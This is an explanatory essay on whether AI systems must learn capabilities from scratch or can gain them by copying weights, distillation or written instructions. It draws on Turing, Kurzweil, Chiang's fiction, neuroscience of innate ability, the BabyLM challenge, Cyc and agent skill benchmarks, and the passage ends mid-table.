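# Whether advanced AI systems must learn from scratch like humans or can be given capabilities by copying data

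## What learning from scratch and copying a skill mean for a machine

Everyone who wants to speak French has to practise, because nobody can copy the ability from one brain to another. AI systems built on neural networks, including the well-known chatbots, also acquire their abilities gradually, through training. But training produces a file of numbers that people can easily copy. It is therefore unclear how much of the human pattern, in which every learner starts near the beginning, applies to machines.

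If copying is enough, an ability that took one system months to acquire could reach many others in an afternoon, but if each system has to learn for itself, every new one takes about as long as the original. Most real cases fall somewhere in between, depending largely on what the receiving system already contains.

### How a network learns

An artificial neural network is a long arithmetical formula. Numbers go in (such as the brightness of pixels or a coded piece of text), the formula multiplies and adds them in many layers, and numbers come out. The multipliers are the network's weights, also called parameters. Engineers choose the formula's general shape, called its architecture, and training determines the weights. A large language model, a network that produces text, has billions of weights, and they contain whatever it has learned.

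Suppose a minimal network, with a single weight w, estimates a taxi fare from the length of the ride using the formula fare = w × distance. The value of w before training is its initialisation. Engineers usually draw initial values at random; say they draw 1. The first training example is a ride of 2 kilometres that cost 6 euros. The network outputs 1 × 2 = 2 euros, which is 4 euros too low.

The training software measures this mistake with a quantity called the loss, here the square of the error, or 16. It then calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change if w rose slightly. For a squared error, the gradient is 2 × (output − true fare) × distance, or 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16. Because the gradient is negative, raising w slightly would reduce the loss. The software therefore raises w by the size of the gradient times a small constant called the learning rate. With a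 learning rate of 0.05, the new weight is 1 + 0.05 × 16 = 1.8, and the estimate for the same ride rises from 2 euros to 3.60.

A second step takes w to 2.28 and a third to about 2.57. After ten steps, w is about 2.99, close to the true price of 3 euros per kilometre, which nobody typed in. Training repeats this step on many examples, adjusting all the weights at once. Anybody could solve for the answer directly with one weight and one ride, but there is no practical way to do that with billions of weights and examples that move them in different directions, so training proceeds by small corrections.

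Now suppose somebody wants a second taxi network. They could start from another random number and repeat the ten steps, or they could copy 2.99 into the new formula, which takes one operation. Copying works only because both formulas are the same. If the second formula measured distance in miles, 2.99 would give wrong fares.

The philosopher Catherine Stinson, in *Raising an AI Teenager*, likens training to an old-fashioned schoolroom, where a teacher quizzes the pupil and corrects the mistakes. The comparison is fair if "correct" means a gradient step. For a language model, most of the quiz is ordinary text. The network receives a passage and outputs a probability for every word or fragment of a word that might come next, and the loss is small if the actual next one got a high probability. This stage, called pretraining, needs no human grader because the text supplies the answers. The resulting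 network is called a base model.

Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of data, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. It uses the same gradient step but starts from the base model's weights instead of random ones, so a fine-tuned model has not learned its speciality from scratch. Context is the text that a user or a program gives the model while it works, such as the manual of an unfamiliar programming language. With the manual in its context, a model may write programs in that language, but its weights do not change, and it loses the ability in a new conversation without the manual.

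### Four routes, and two questions

Once one system has a skill, there are broadly four ways for a second system to get it.

- Copying all the weights turns the second system into a duplicate of the first, faults included, provided that the two have the same architecture.
- Moving part of the weights means transferring only the numbers, or the changes in them, that engineers take to carry the skill, into a network whose other weights stay as they were.
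- Training on the first system's outputs, which researchers call distillation, leaves the first system's weights where they are and uses its answers as the examples for a second network, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when it trained smaller models on answers from its model R1.
- Supplying text puts a description of the skill into the second system's context, where it helps only if that system can already understand and follow it.

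Discussions of the subject often confuse whether the first system to gain a skill must acquire it gradually with whether every later system must do so too. For people the answer to both questions is mostly yes, which may be why they are hard to keep apart. For pocket calculators the answer to both is no, since no calculator ever practised arithmetic. Evidence that a skill is slow to acquire the first time is not, by itself, evidence that it is slow to transfer to later systems. The taxi network, for example, took ten steps to find its number, but copying it took one operation.

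### From Turing's child machine to Kurzweil's ports

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) was concerned with how a machine first acquires a skill. He wanted a machine that could pass for a human in written conversation, and he guessed that it would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. Sixty people working at that rate for fifty years would produce roughly 1.1 billion digits, so they might just finish the job by hand "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket", but he thought a quicker method was desirable.

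Turing proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He described an adult mind as the product of its initial state, its education and its other experience. He hoped that the initial state was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, because it would then be easy to program. As a first approximation, he assumed that educating the program would take about as much work as educating a human child. He expected the experimenter to try several child programs and keep the ones that learned well. In present terms, the child program corresponds loosely to an architecture with its initialisation, and the education to training.

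Turing also saw that the speed of education depends on how much information each correction carries. If a teacher can only reward and punish, the pupil receives no more information than the number of rewards and punishments. He imagined a child who has to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, which would take a great many blows. He wanted the teacher to also be able to tell the machine things in some form of language. A yes or no carries at most one bit, while naming one word out of 50,000 can carry nearly 16. In pretraining, a network learns what the next word was, which is one reason training on text is so efficient compared with training on reward alone.

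Turing also wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what goes on inside it. This matters little when copying a whole network, but it matters a great deal when copying only one skill, such as its knowledge of French, because the copier must know where in the file that skill is stored. Turing discussed the education of a single machine and did not consider what would happen when people wanted a second.

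Fifty years later, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil centred his case on copying a skill after it has been learned, in *Will My PC Be Smarter Than I Am?* (2000), an article for Time magazine. He wrote that if he learns French, he cannot download it to the reader, because his knowledge is a vast pattern of connections between neurons and concentrations of chemicals that nobody can access quickly. Machines would have "quick-downloading ports", so once one computer had learned a skill, it could immediately share it with billions of others. Kurzweil considered this a key advantage of machines over people, and he repeated the claim in Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008).

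Neither article discusses at length how the first computer learns French. Kurzweil (2013) addressed this in *How to Make a Mind*, an excerpt from a book published the previous year. He described a digital neocortex, an artificial version of the brain region he holds responsible for hierarchical thinking. Like a biological neocortex, it would need "many iterations of education" to learn a new skill, but it could then pass the skill to every other digital neocortex immediately. So Kurzweil agrees with Turing about how a machine first acquires a skill, and his machines differ from humans only in how they transfer it afterwards. He would also reduce what the first machine had to learn by starting it with networks that could already recognise speech, printed characters and the structures of language.

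Kurzweil was right about copying whole networks. A network of seven billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fits in a 14-gigabyte file, which can be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about two minutes. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton later based a general comparison of brains and digital systems on this difference in how easily they can copy what they have learned.

A person who could download French would expect to keep her memories, her profession and her Italian. But overwriting all of a network's weights with those of a French-speaking network gives it French and erases everything it had before, leaving two copies of the French-speaking network. Kurzweil's word "share" suggests adding a skill to a machine that already has others, but for that he offered only the port, and did not explain what would go through it or how it would fit what was already there. "Immediately"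 is a fair description where the machines are identical or where the owner does not mind replacing one with the other. For machines with different histories, it was a hope about the remaining three routes.

### Is experience incompressible?

The best-known statement on the other side comes from a work of fiction, Ted Chiang's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010). Ana Alvarado, a former zookeeper, trains "digients", digital creatures that live in a virtual world and that a company called Blue Gamma sells as pets. After the company fails, she goes on raising one of them, Jax, for years. She later asks a maker of household robots to pay for moving the creatures to a newer platform, but its researchers want superhuman intelligence and won't wait for creatures that are still like teenagers to mature. Ana thinks, but doesn't say, that the common sense gained from twenty years in the world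 takes twenty years to create. Nobody can assemble equivalent rules of thumb in less time, because "experience is algorithmically incompressible".

Stinson quotes the line to support her view that general intelligence in a machine would require several senses, the ability to act, and dealings with people, and that statistics about the world are no substitute for experience of it. Her view concerns what the first learner has to go through, and is compatible with copying that learner afterwards. Chiang's phrase sounds stronger, as though mathematics ruled out any shortcut, but whether it does depends on what "incompressible" means.

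The term belongs to algorithmic complexity theory, which deals with strings of binary digits. In an introduction to the subject, the computer scientist Nick Szabo measures an object's complexity by the length of its shortest description, where a description is a computer program that prints the string and then stops. A string of a million ones has a very short description because a single line of code can print it. A string is incompressible if no program shorter than the string itself prints it.

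At every length, some binary strings have no description shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of n digits but only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 possible descriptions with fewer than n digits, so at least one string has no shorter description. The same count shows that fewer than one string in 500 has a description at least ten digits shorter than itself.

A record of a million coin tosses takes eleven and a half days to make at one toss a second, and almost certainly no description of it is more than a few digits shorter than the record itself. Yet it fits into 125 kilobytes, and any computer can copy it in a fraction of a second. The copying program reads and writes one digit at a time, so it never needs a shorter description. Because the record is incompressible, the sender has to transmit all million digits, but the receiver doesn't have to toss the coin. So even if Ana is entirely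 right about experience, her principle applies only to how a capability is first acquired, not to how it is later transferred.

Compressibility may not settle first acquisition either, because it measures length and Ana's complaint is about time. Logical depth fits her complaint better. The physicist Charles Bennett proposed this measure to distinguish a system that is merely capable of complex behaviour from one in which the behaviour has actually occurred. Roughly, an object is deep if even its shortest descriptions need a very long computation to produce it. The record of coin tosses is shallow because its shortest program contains the whole string and just prints it. A table of perfect play for chess endings is deep because a fairly short program can generate it, but only after an enormous amount of computation. An educated mind might be like the table. If it is, the first one takes a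 long time to make however clever its makers are, but later ones could be copied without repeating the computation, as chess tables are every day when people download them.

What a learner retains from an experience can also be much smaller than the experience itself. A thousand taxi rides leave the taxi network with one number. Even if a person's twenty years of experience have no shorter description, the resulting competence could take far less information to describe, and a learner with better examples might reach it sooner. Common sense may still be more like the coin tosses, which can't be compressed, than like the fare, which follows a short rule. Experiments would have to settle this, because theorems about strings can't.

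Finally, the figure of twenty years comes from human lives. In Chiang's own story, new digients need a few months of subjective time to learn to see and to move their limbs, and Blue Gamma runs them fast enough to finish this in about a week. It slows them to normal speed when they are ready for language and company, because those involve people, and human teachers can't be sped up. Chiang gives some reason to think that this limit is real, at least for his creatures, since most of the groups that researchers run at high speed without human company lose the skills they came with. But the limit applies only to teaching that involves people, so it is narrower than the word "incompressible" suggests.

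### Copies in Chiang's story

In the paragraph after the famous line, Chiang's heroine, Ana, grants that somebody could take a snapshot of all that experience, duplicate it "ad infinitum", and sell the copies cheaply or give them away. She objects on moral grounds, because each copy would still have lived a lifetime, with its own hopes and disappointments, and would deserve a respect that a company looking for products cannot give. The line therefore does not show that every AI needs a childhood of its own.

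The rest of the plot is consistent with this. It is fiction, so it isn't evidence about real networks, but Chiang thought through with some care what copying would and would not achieve. Marco and Polo, two of Blue Gamma's digients, have the same genome but different personalities. The company started Polo when Marco was already two years old, and although they are inseparable, Marco is more outgoing and Polo more cautious. Copying a genome passes on the capacity to learn, while copying a snapshot passes on everything the digient has learned. The owner of a digient called Drayta trains him once to solve logic puzzles and then releases copies to the public. Soon so many players bring a Drayta along that game companies consider redesigning their games. When hackers make it possible to copy digients without permission, an AI institute collects the ones that can read, even though its researchers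 had never been willing to raise any themselves.

The most instructive case is Andro, a digient whose owner, Bryce Talbot, has trained him as a personal assistant. A software company asks for demonstration copies. The copies have all of Andro's skills, but they also have his attachment to Talbot and refuse to work for anyone else. The company tries a filter that makes each new owner look and sound like Talbot, but it works for only a couple of hours. The company then buys Andro's genome and the full archive of his saved states, hires Talbot, and has a team restore earlier versions and retrain them. It takes several years to raise an Andro who will accept any owner, after which the company sells hundreds of thousands of copies. Copying the whole system had also copied an unwanted trait that nobody could remove separately. The company had to pay for more training to fix this, but only once,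 because it could copy the result.

A copy also needs software that can run it. When the digients' virtual world closes, other breeds move to its successor, but nobody has ported Blue Gamma's engine to the new platform. Millions of snapshots of Blue Gamma's digients are probably in archives around the world, each containing everything that the digient had learned, but none can run in the new world until programmers port the engine.

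## What a human learner starts with

A human newborn, like one of Chiang's digients, starts with a genome, and evolution shaped the human one over hundreds of millions of years. If that genome already holds much of what an adult can do, then people don't learn from scratch either, though they are the usual example of learners who do, and comparing a child to a randomly initialised network is misleading.

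### Too small for a wiring diagram

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador compares the size of the genome with that of the brain's wiring diagram in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019).

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each position holds one of four letters, which takes two bits to record, so the genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Zador rounds this up to a gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with more than a thousand connections, or synapses, which makes at least 10¹⁴ synapses. A list of them would have to identify the neuron at the far end of each one, which takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits. The list therefore needs 37 × 10¹⁴ = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 460 terabytes. Even if the genome described only the brain, it would be some 600,000 times too small to hold this list.

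This limit doesn't apply to small animals. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. Identifying one of 302 neurons takes a little over 8 bits, so a list of the neuron each synapse connects to fits in about 7 kilobytes. Worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring.

For a brain like ours, the genome can encode only rules for growing the wiring and changing it with experience. A rule can be far shorter than a full description of the wiring it produces. Zador's simplest example is a grid, where the rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" can wire any number of neurons. A more interesting example is the instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, which can be stated in a sentence but takes a vast amount of computation to carry out.

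The Go instruction also shows the limit of this argument. The genome is too small to list every synapse, but that doesn't establish whether its rules build a brain with finished skills or one that merely learns well. Its 750 megabytes are also enough to store 375 million weights at two bytes each. Finding out what is inborn requires studying young animals.

### What animals can do untaught

A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders can hunt from the start. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ greatly in tunnel length and complexity. Young raised by a foster mother of another species still dig like their biological parents, so they can't have learned the design from the mother that raised them.

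Zador explains such cases with a thought experiment. Suppose one species performs at 98 per cent of its adult level at birth, while a competitor starts at 50 per cent and needs a month of learning to reach the same adult level. The first species wins, because more of its young survive the month and its generations are shorter. Learning is an advantage only if it leads to a higher final level, as it does when the environment changes too fast for the genome to adapt. A fruit-eating animal may inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

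Animals often inherit the ability to learn something and fill in the details from experience. Rats have neurons called place cells, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular spot. Together these cells form a map of the rat's surroundings. Pups form one the first time they explore an open space outside the nest, so the ability to make maps is innate, but every new environment needs a new map. Zador thinks that most animal behaviour is innate and that innate structure also lets animals learn as fast as they do. He grants that humans are an outlier, since they probably spend more time learning than any other animal.

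### Byrnes's division of the brain

Zador writes about the brain as a whole, but Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks inborn and learned skills depend largely on different parts of it. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (last revised in 2026), he says that a part of the brain learns from scratch if its outputs at first help the animal no more often than chance would, and become useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. His main example is memory, because the ability to recall things is useless until there is something to recall.

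Byrnes's view differs from the old idea of a blank slate because he allows the genome to specify the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each region learns, all of which may be complicated. A randomly initialised network also has an architecture and a training method that somebody chose, but it still outputs garbage until training starts.

Byrnes hypothesizes that over 90 per cent of the human brain by volume learns from scratch. This includes the cortex and striatum, which make up about 80 per cent of the brain, and the cerebellum, which makes up about 10 per cent. The brainstem and hypothalamus work from birth. Inborn behaviour is therefore compatible with his hypothesis as long as these built-in parts can produce it. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds and connects directly to another that makes the mice run. Built-in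 parts can also guide learning in the parts that start empty. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can distinguish good songs from bad ones but has no instructions for singing. The bird would learn to sing by trial and error, and every bird of the species would end up with the same song.

One piece of his evidence is that the cortex looks fairly similar throughout, although different areas of an adult's cortex handle vision, planning or language. A single learning method given different inputs would explain this, much as one network architecture can learn to produce text, images or music. But the argument depends on the cortex being fairly uniform, and neuroscientists disagree about how uniform it is.

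A more specific argument concerns granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many combinations before passing them on. The cerebellum alone has about 50 billion of them. Byrnes thinks the mixing is random at small scales, partly because a genome of under a gigabyte could hardly specify each connection, and partly because genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of comparable cells. If he is right, the genome can't determine what a particular granule cell's signal will mean, so the neurons that receive it have to learn how to use it. The argument seems sound where the mixing occurs, but he isn't sure that the fly result carries over to vertebrates, and not every area of the cortex has such cells.

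Byrnes's own confidence comes mostly from years of assuming the hypothesis and trying to explain facts of psychology with it, which he reports keeps working. That experience is a reasonable basis for his belief but gives other people only a weak reason to share it, because a flexible enough account can fit many facts.

### What infants seem to know

Many psychologists disagree with him. The best known, such as Steven Pinker and Elizabeth Spelke, hold that infants start with some knowledge of objects, numbers or other people. In a 1985 experiment, Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees, then placed a box in its path. The infants looked longer when the screen appeared to swing through the box than when it stopped against it, as though they expected the hidden box to still be there.

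Critics later found that infants of about this age look longer at the full swing even without a box, perhaps because it involves more movement. Five-month-olds have also had time to learn. Byrnes points out that a three-month-old has had 4 million waking seconds to learn from, and at the same rate a five-month-old has had well over 6 million.

Studies of faces avoid some of this trouble. Zador cites evidence that infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, and that monkeys raised without seeing any faces prefer faces when first shown them. *Complex computation from developmental priors* lists the recognition of face-like shapes in the womb among abilities that seem hard-coded. The monkey evidence is the most convincing, since the monkeys had no faces to learn from. It is good evidence against a blank slate but weaker evidence against Byrnes's hypothesis, in which the brainstem can direct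 attention to faces while the cortex learns whose faces they are.

Some abilities attributed to newborns may not exist. Textbooks have long reported that newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue. Byrnes notes that infants also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music, so the gesture may just be a response to anything interesting. Even when a behaviour is real, researchers still have to work out which part of the brain produces it, which is hard in an infant.

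Language is the most disputed case. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that the sentences a child hears fit infinitely many grammars, and that children could not all settle on the same one unless inborn constraints excluded the others. If a network without such constraints learned grammar from only as much language as a child hears, that would weaken his argument.

### How much experience a child gets

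Until recently, no such network could be tested fairly, because language models are trained on far more words than children hear. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) estimates that a child needs fewer than 100 million words, which is about what a child hears by age 13, assuming 21,000 words a day. Pretraining commonly uses trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Ten trillion tokens are about 7.5 trillion English words, or 75,000 times what a child hears by 13.

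The computer scientist Yann LeCun objected in 2024 that this comparison leaves out vision. He estimated that the two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres in total and that each fibre carries about 10 bytes per second, for a total of 20 megabytes per second. A four-year-old who has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds, would have taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes. LeCun counted the text for a large language model as 10¹³ tokens of 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, about one-fiftieth of the child's total. In later talks he lowered his estimate to one byte per second for each fibre, which removes most of the difference.

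Neither version is a good measure of how much there was to learn. An hour of staring at the ceiling delivers 72 gigabytes at LeCun's first rate, almost all of it predictable from the first second. Unpredictable data can also be uninformative, since the result of one coin toss teaches nothing about the next. Text is small partly because people have already done much of the selecting and condensing. Writing that stoves burn fingers takes far fewer bytes than seeing it happen. Children who are blind from birth miss nearly all of LeCun's 10¹⁵ bytes, yet they learn to talk and reason.

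Still, the signal has some value that a byte count of text doesn't measure. Few people write down how a cloth falls off a table, but a child can find out by pulling the cloth. Children mainly lack labels. Zador mentions a system that learned to answer questions about images from more than 10 million question-answer pairs. At one question per second, day and night, a child would need almost four months to get through them.

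### Language models on a child's ration

BabyLM is a yearly competition, started in 2023, to train the best language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. Its fourth round, which adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese, leads up to a workshop in Budapest later in October 2026. The latest overall results are therefore from the third round, which Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*.

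The main grammar test consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one point, such as "the dogs near the gate bark" and "the dogs near the gate barks". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence the higher probability. Some models trained on about as many words as a child encounters did about as well on this test as a Llama model with 70 billion weights, which Meta had trained on trillions of tokens. They did worse than both Llama and people on a set of broader tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and only slightly better than guessing on a test of everyday knowledge about the world.

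So learning grammar seems to take much less text than learning about the world. This fits the suspicion that children learn about the world mostly from something other than sentences, but doesn't prove it.

The organisers also wanted to test the models by putting instructions and examples in their context, but gave up because models trained on so little text can't reliably use that information. They cite research in which models developed the internal mechanisms for learning from context only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and a written description of a skill can't replace that training.

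Training models more like children has helped surprisingly little. Many entrants gave their models easy text before hard text, but changing the network or the training task worked better. A new track let a larger model comment on the learner's sentences, as a parent might. The track's winner averaged 54.4 on the language tasks, while the best new entry that learned from 100 million words of plain text averaged 58.4. The strongest baseline, which used a winning design from the year before, averaged 63.0.

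The training data for these models is also less like a child's than its size suggests. A model that goes through 100 million words ten times processes a billion, while an infant hears each sentence once (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026, *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*). The winner on the language tasks in the third round's 10-million-word track trained on no speech addressed to children. Bazin and colleagues conclude that such models generally remain below human level on syntax, and that realistic child-directed text has mixed effects. Wilcox and colleagues (2025), who include organisers of the competition, accept that the models do not yet learn in a humanly plausible way, but consider it established that a human-sized dataset can teach robust generalisations about language. These findings count against Chomsky's argument but do not refute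 it, because models with no inborn grammar learn a lot about language but still fall short of people.

The current round's entries further blur the meaning of "from scratch". *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) describes the model that led the multilingual track at the time of submission. It learned from text that a large language model had summarised and translated, so part of its advantage came from a system trained on vastly more text than any child encounters. Children have a similar advantage, because they learn a language from people who already speak it and don't have to invent it themselves.

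### Evolution as pretraining or as the design of a learner

Evolution is the obvious candidate to explain how children learn language from so few words. Zador describes evolution and learning as nested loops. The inner loop changes a brain during one life, and the outer loop changes the genome over generations, with the number of offspring as its reward. An engineer who trains a network from random weights has to do the work of both loops, so Zador thinks "supervised evolution" would be about as good a name for the process as "supervised learning". If he is right, the trillions of tokens used to train a language model correspond to the history of a species plus a childhood, and an infant resembles a base model that is ready for fine-tuning.

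The resemblance is limited because a base model passes on all its weights, while the genome passes on 750 megabytes and none of the synaptic changes from the parents' experience. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* treats the genome as a lossy compression of the brain's wiring and suggests that this compression may be useful, since it favours simple circuits that can be reused elsewhere and adapt to change.

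Byrnes rejects the phrase "evolutionary pretraining" because a pretrained network does useful things before any fine-tuning, and he denies that an untaught cortex does. He thinks evolution supplied a very good learning method and the built-in parts that steer it. Deer mice show that evolution can also produce finished skills, so the disagreement is about the cortex, and studies of newborns can't yet settle it. Byrnes probably has the better case for the most abstract human abilities, since people worked out quantum mechanics and nothing in their ancestors' lives could have pretrained them for it.

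The two views lead to different forecasts for the first capable machine. If evolution was pretraining, developers have to make up for it with a long initial training run, and better learning methods may never reduce the data needed to one childhood's worth. If evolution mainly designed a learner, today's enormous runs are a sign of poor methods. A better method might need no more experience than a person gets, and its description could be no larger than the genome. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) says that with so little data, a model's behaviour depends mostly on its architecture, training method and initialisation. On either view, then, what a learner starts with matters more when the dataset is small.

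The forecasts for the second machine are nearly the same whichever account of evolution is true, because an engineer who has the first machine's weights can start from them.

In *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, Stefik and Price (2024) advocate robots and other embodied systems that learn more like humans, starting with a few innate competences and learning the rest by acting in the world and interacting with people. They reported that such systems had not yet surpassed the abilities of children too young to walk. They hope that developmental AIs will share what they learn, so that each one doesn't have to learn everything on its own.

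## Cyc and agent skill files as knowledge written down for machines

People can write down much of what they know, so readers don't have to repeat the years of work behind it. A machine that could use such text could gain that knowledge without learning it from experience, as a child does, or copying another system's weights. The largest early attempt at this was Cyc, which the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to give a logic program common sense. About forty years later, companies started giving language models short files of instructions called agent skills. In both approaches, the machine uses the text without being trained on it.

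### Lenat's reason for writing facts by hand

Lenat had earlier written programs that made discoveries by applying rules of thumb. One of them, Eurisko, could also change its own rules, and it won tournaments with unconventional tactics. But the programs stalled after some promising early discoveries. Lenat concluded that machines learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Encyclopedia writers, for example, don't mention that a person in Paris isn't also in Rome, because they assume every reader knows this. A machine without such background knowledge can't learn much from an encyclopedia.

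He therefore planned to have people enter background knowledge by hand until the system had enough of it to read, ask questions and learn the rest by itself. The work started at a research consortium in Texas, and his company, Cycorp, took it over in 1995.

Cyc's staff write each fact as a formal statement, called an axiom. In slightly simplified notation, three axioms might be:

- `(isa Fido Dog)`: Fido is a dog.
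- `(genls Dog Chordate)`: every dog is a chordate, a member of the group that includes all animals with a backbone.
- `(implies (isa ?X Chordate) (thereExists ?Y (and (isa ?Y FemaleAnimal) (biologicalMother ?X ?Y))))`: for every chordate X, there is a female animal Y that is X's biological mother.

Suppose a user asks whether Fido has a mother. The inference engine, the program that draws conclusions from the axioms, looks for a rule whose conclusion has the right form and finds the third axiom. With Fido in place of X, the rule applies if Fido is a chordate. That is not itself an axiom, but Cyc also has a general rule that a member of one collection belongs to every larger collection containing that one. Fido is a dog and all dogs are chordates, so Fido is a chordate and has a mother. Cyc derived this conclusion without anyone entering it, and users can check the steps.

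Cyc's staff had to write the rule about mothers only once. To add a thousand more dogs, they needed only a thousand short axioms, and the engine could infer that each one has a mother. But common sense contains an enormous number of rules, many with exceptions. The staff divided the axioms into microtheories, each of which had to be free of contradictions but could contradict the others. Cyc could therefore hold a statement about a novel that contradicted one about the real world.

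Cyc grew from about 1 million axioms in 1994 to about 24.5 million in 2017, and people wrote most of them by hand. By 2002 the project had taken 60 million dollars and 600 person-years of work. The Cleveland Clinic, for example, used Cyc to help researchers ask questions about heart and chest surgery in ordinary language. But Cyc never became able to learn the rest by itself.

Copying Cyc's knowledge was not difficult. Cycorp gave away part of the knowledge base as OpenCyc, whose last edition, from 2012, had 239,000 concepts and about 2 million facts. Most of these facts only recorded which categories belong to larger ones, so the file contained the information that dogs are chordates but little about what dogs do. Cycorp withdrew OpenCyc in 2017, partly because people kept mistaking it for all of Cyc.

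### Whether Cyc knew anything

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about Cyc during a longer debate on how suddenly AI might improve. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions, quotes both. Hanson was impressed by Cyc's size and how well its parts fitted together. He took from Lenat the lesson that a system's architecture matters less than what it knows, and that researchers had been too comfortable starting every project from scratch. If another architecture worked better, he expected serious AI projects to translate Cyc's knowledge into it.

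Yudkowsky replied that knowledge "isn't being able to repeat back English statements". He proposed replacing every English name in an AI with a random symbol and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would play as well as before. Cyc might still be able to count and check some simple sets of axioms for consistency, but he called the rest bogus.

Under this test, the axioms about Fido become `(isa G1 G2)`, `(genls G2 G3)` and a rule that every G3 has some G4 standing in relation G5 to it. The inference engine still concludes that G1 has a G4, because it never used the English words. But the same axioms would also fit a plumber's bill, with G1 as the bill, G2 as plumbing bills, G3 as invoices and G4 as the customers who have to pay them. A person reading the word "mother" would think of milk, birth or family resemblance, but the inference engine could use those associations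 only if somebody had entered axioms about them too.

More axioms would leave fewer possible interpretations of the symbols. Dogs have four legs and mothers are older than their young, but neither is true of invoices, and 25 million axioms might fit little except the real world. Meaningless symbols can't be the whole problem either, because a language model receives its words as code numbers, and shuffling those numbers before training would produce an equally good model. The important difference is probably how much each system has recorded about the relations among its symbols. A language model derives these relations from trillions of words, including relations that nobody would think of writing down as rules, while Cyc had only what its staff entered. Hanson conceded something like this in 2011, when he granted that Cyc might have too little information or have it in the wrong format.

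The review sides firmly with Yudkowsky on Cyc's prospects, since today's best AI systems don't need its knowledge and can do far more. That seems right, although Hanson did better in his wider dispute with Yudkowsky over whether AIs could trade learned content. Lenat's view that machines lacked the background knowledge they needed to learn has also held up better than his plan to have people write that knowledge down as axioms. Networks that have learned little learn poorly from written instructions, as the BabyLM organisers found, while networks that have learned a lot can follow them. Those networks got their background knowledge from pretraining.

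### What a skill file contains

An agent is a language model connected to software, called the harness, that lets it read files and run programs. A skill is a folder with a main file of instructions and, optionally, further documents and programs. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) compares writing a skill to preparing an onboarding guide for a new employee. Anthropic later made the skill format an open standard. According to the standard's website, Agent Skills, a skill built once will work in any compatible agent.

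The agent loads a skill in stages. At first the model's context contains only the name and a short description of each installed skill. If a skill seems relevant, the model reads its main file and then opens any others it needs. Anthropic gives the example of PDF forms, which its model Claude could interpret but had trouble filling in. The PDF skill has separate instructions on forms and a small program that extracts a form's fields. Claude can run the program without reading its code, so this part of the skill is ordinary software, and Claude needs to learn only when to use it.

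The instructions affect the model's output through the context. To predict each word, a language model combines its weights with numbers computed from all the earlier words in the context. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described one simple mechanism, the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and raises the probability of the word that followed it. If a story introduces a Captain Zorvex, the model will be more likely to predict "Zorvex" after the next "Captain", although the name never appeared in its training data. Following a procedure takes much more than this, but it also depends on ways of using earlier text that the model learned in training.

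### How much the files help

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how skills affected agents' performance on 87 tasks from eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science. Each task came with an assignment, the necessary data, skills written by people and a program that checked the result. The agents attempted every task three times with the skills and three times without them. The assignments never mentioned the skills, so the agents had to find and choose them. The skills could contain expertise for a class of problems but not the answer to the task.

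Skill files raised the average pass rate from 33.9 per cent to 50.5 per cent across 18 combinations of model and harness. The gain was largest in natural science, at 28.8 percentage points, and smallest in mathematics, at 9.7. Li and colleagues found that skills helped most on tasks that needed specialised procedures rare in pretraining data.

In one task, agents had to use river-flow records to identify places at risk of flooding. Without the skill, they tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and 1.9 per cent of attempts succeeded. The skill gave the distribution that the US Geological Survey uses and the exact function calls for it, and the pass rate rose to 68.5 per cent.

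Users will probably see a smaller average gain, because the reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and chose skills that scored in the top quarter on their own quality measure. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that agents performed substantially worse when they had to pick the right skills from among distracting ones or search for them in a collection of 34,000. Longer instructions don't necessarily help more. In SkillsBench, the five tasks with the longest instructions gained only 0.7 points on average. Agents did worse with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks, sometimes because the instructions prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked.

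### Skills that models write for themselves

If a model could write its own skills, people would not have to. Li and colleagues tried this with three agents. In one session, an agent wrote skills for a task without solving it. In a second session, a fresh copy of the agent attempted the task with only those skills available. The pass rates, in per cent, were:

| Harness and model | No skills | Skills written by the model | Skills written by people |
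|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
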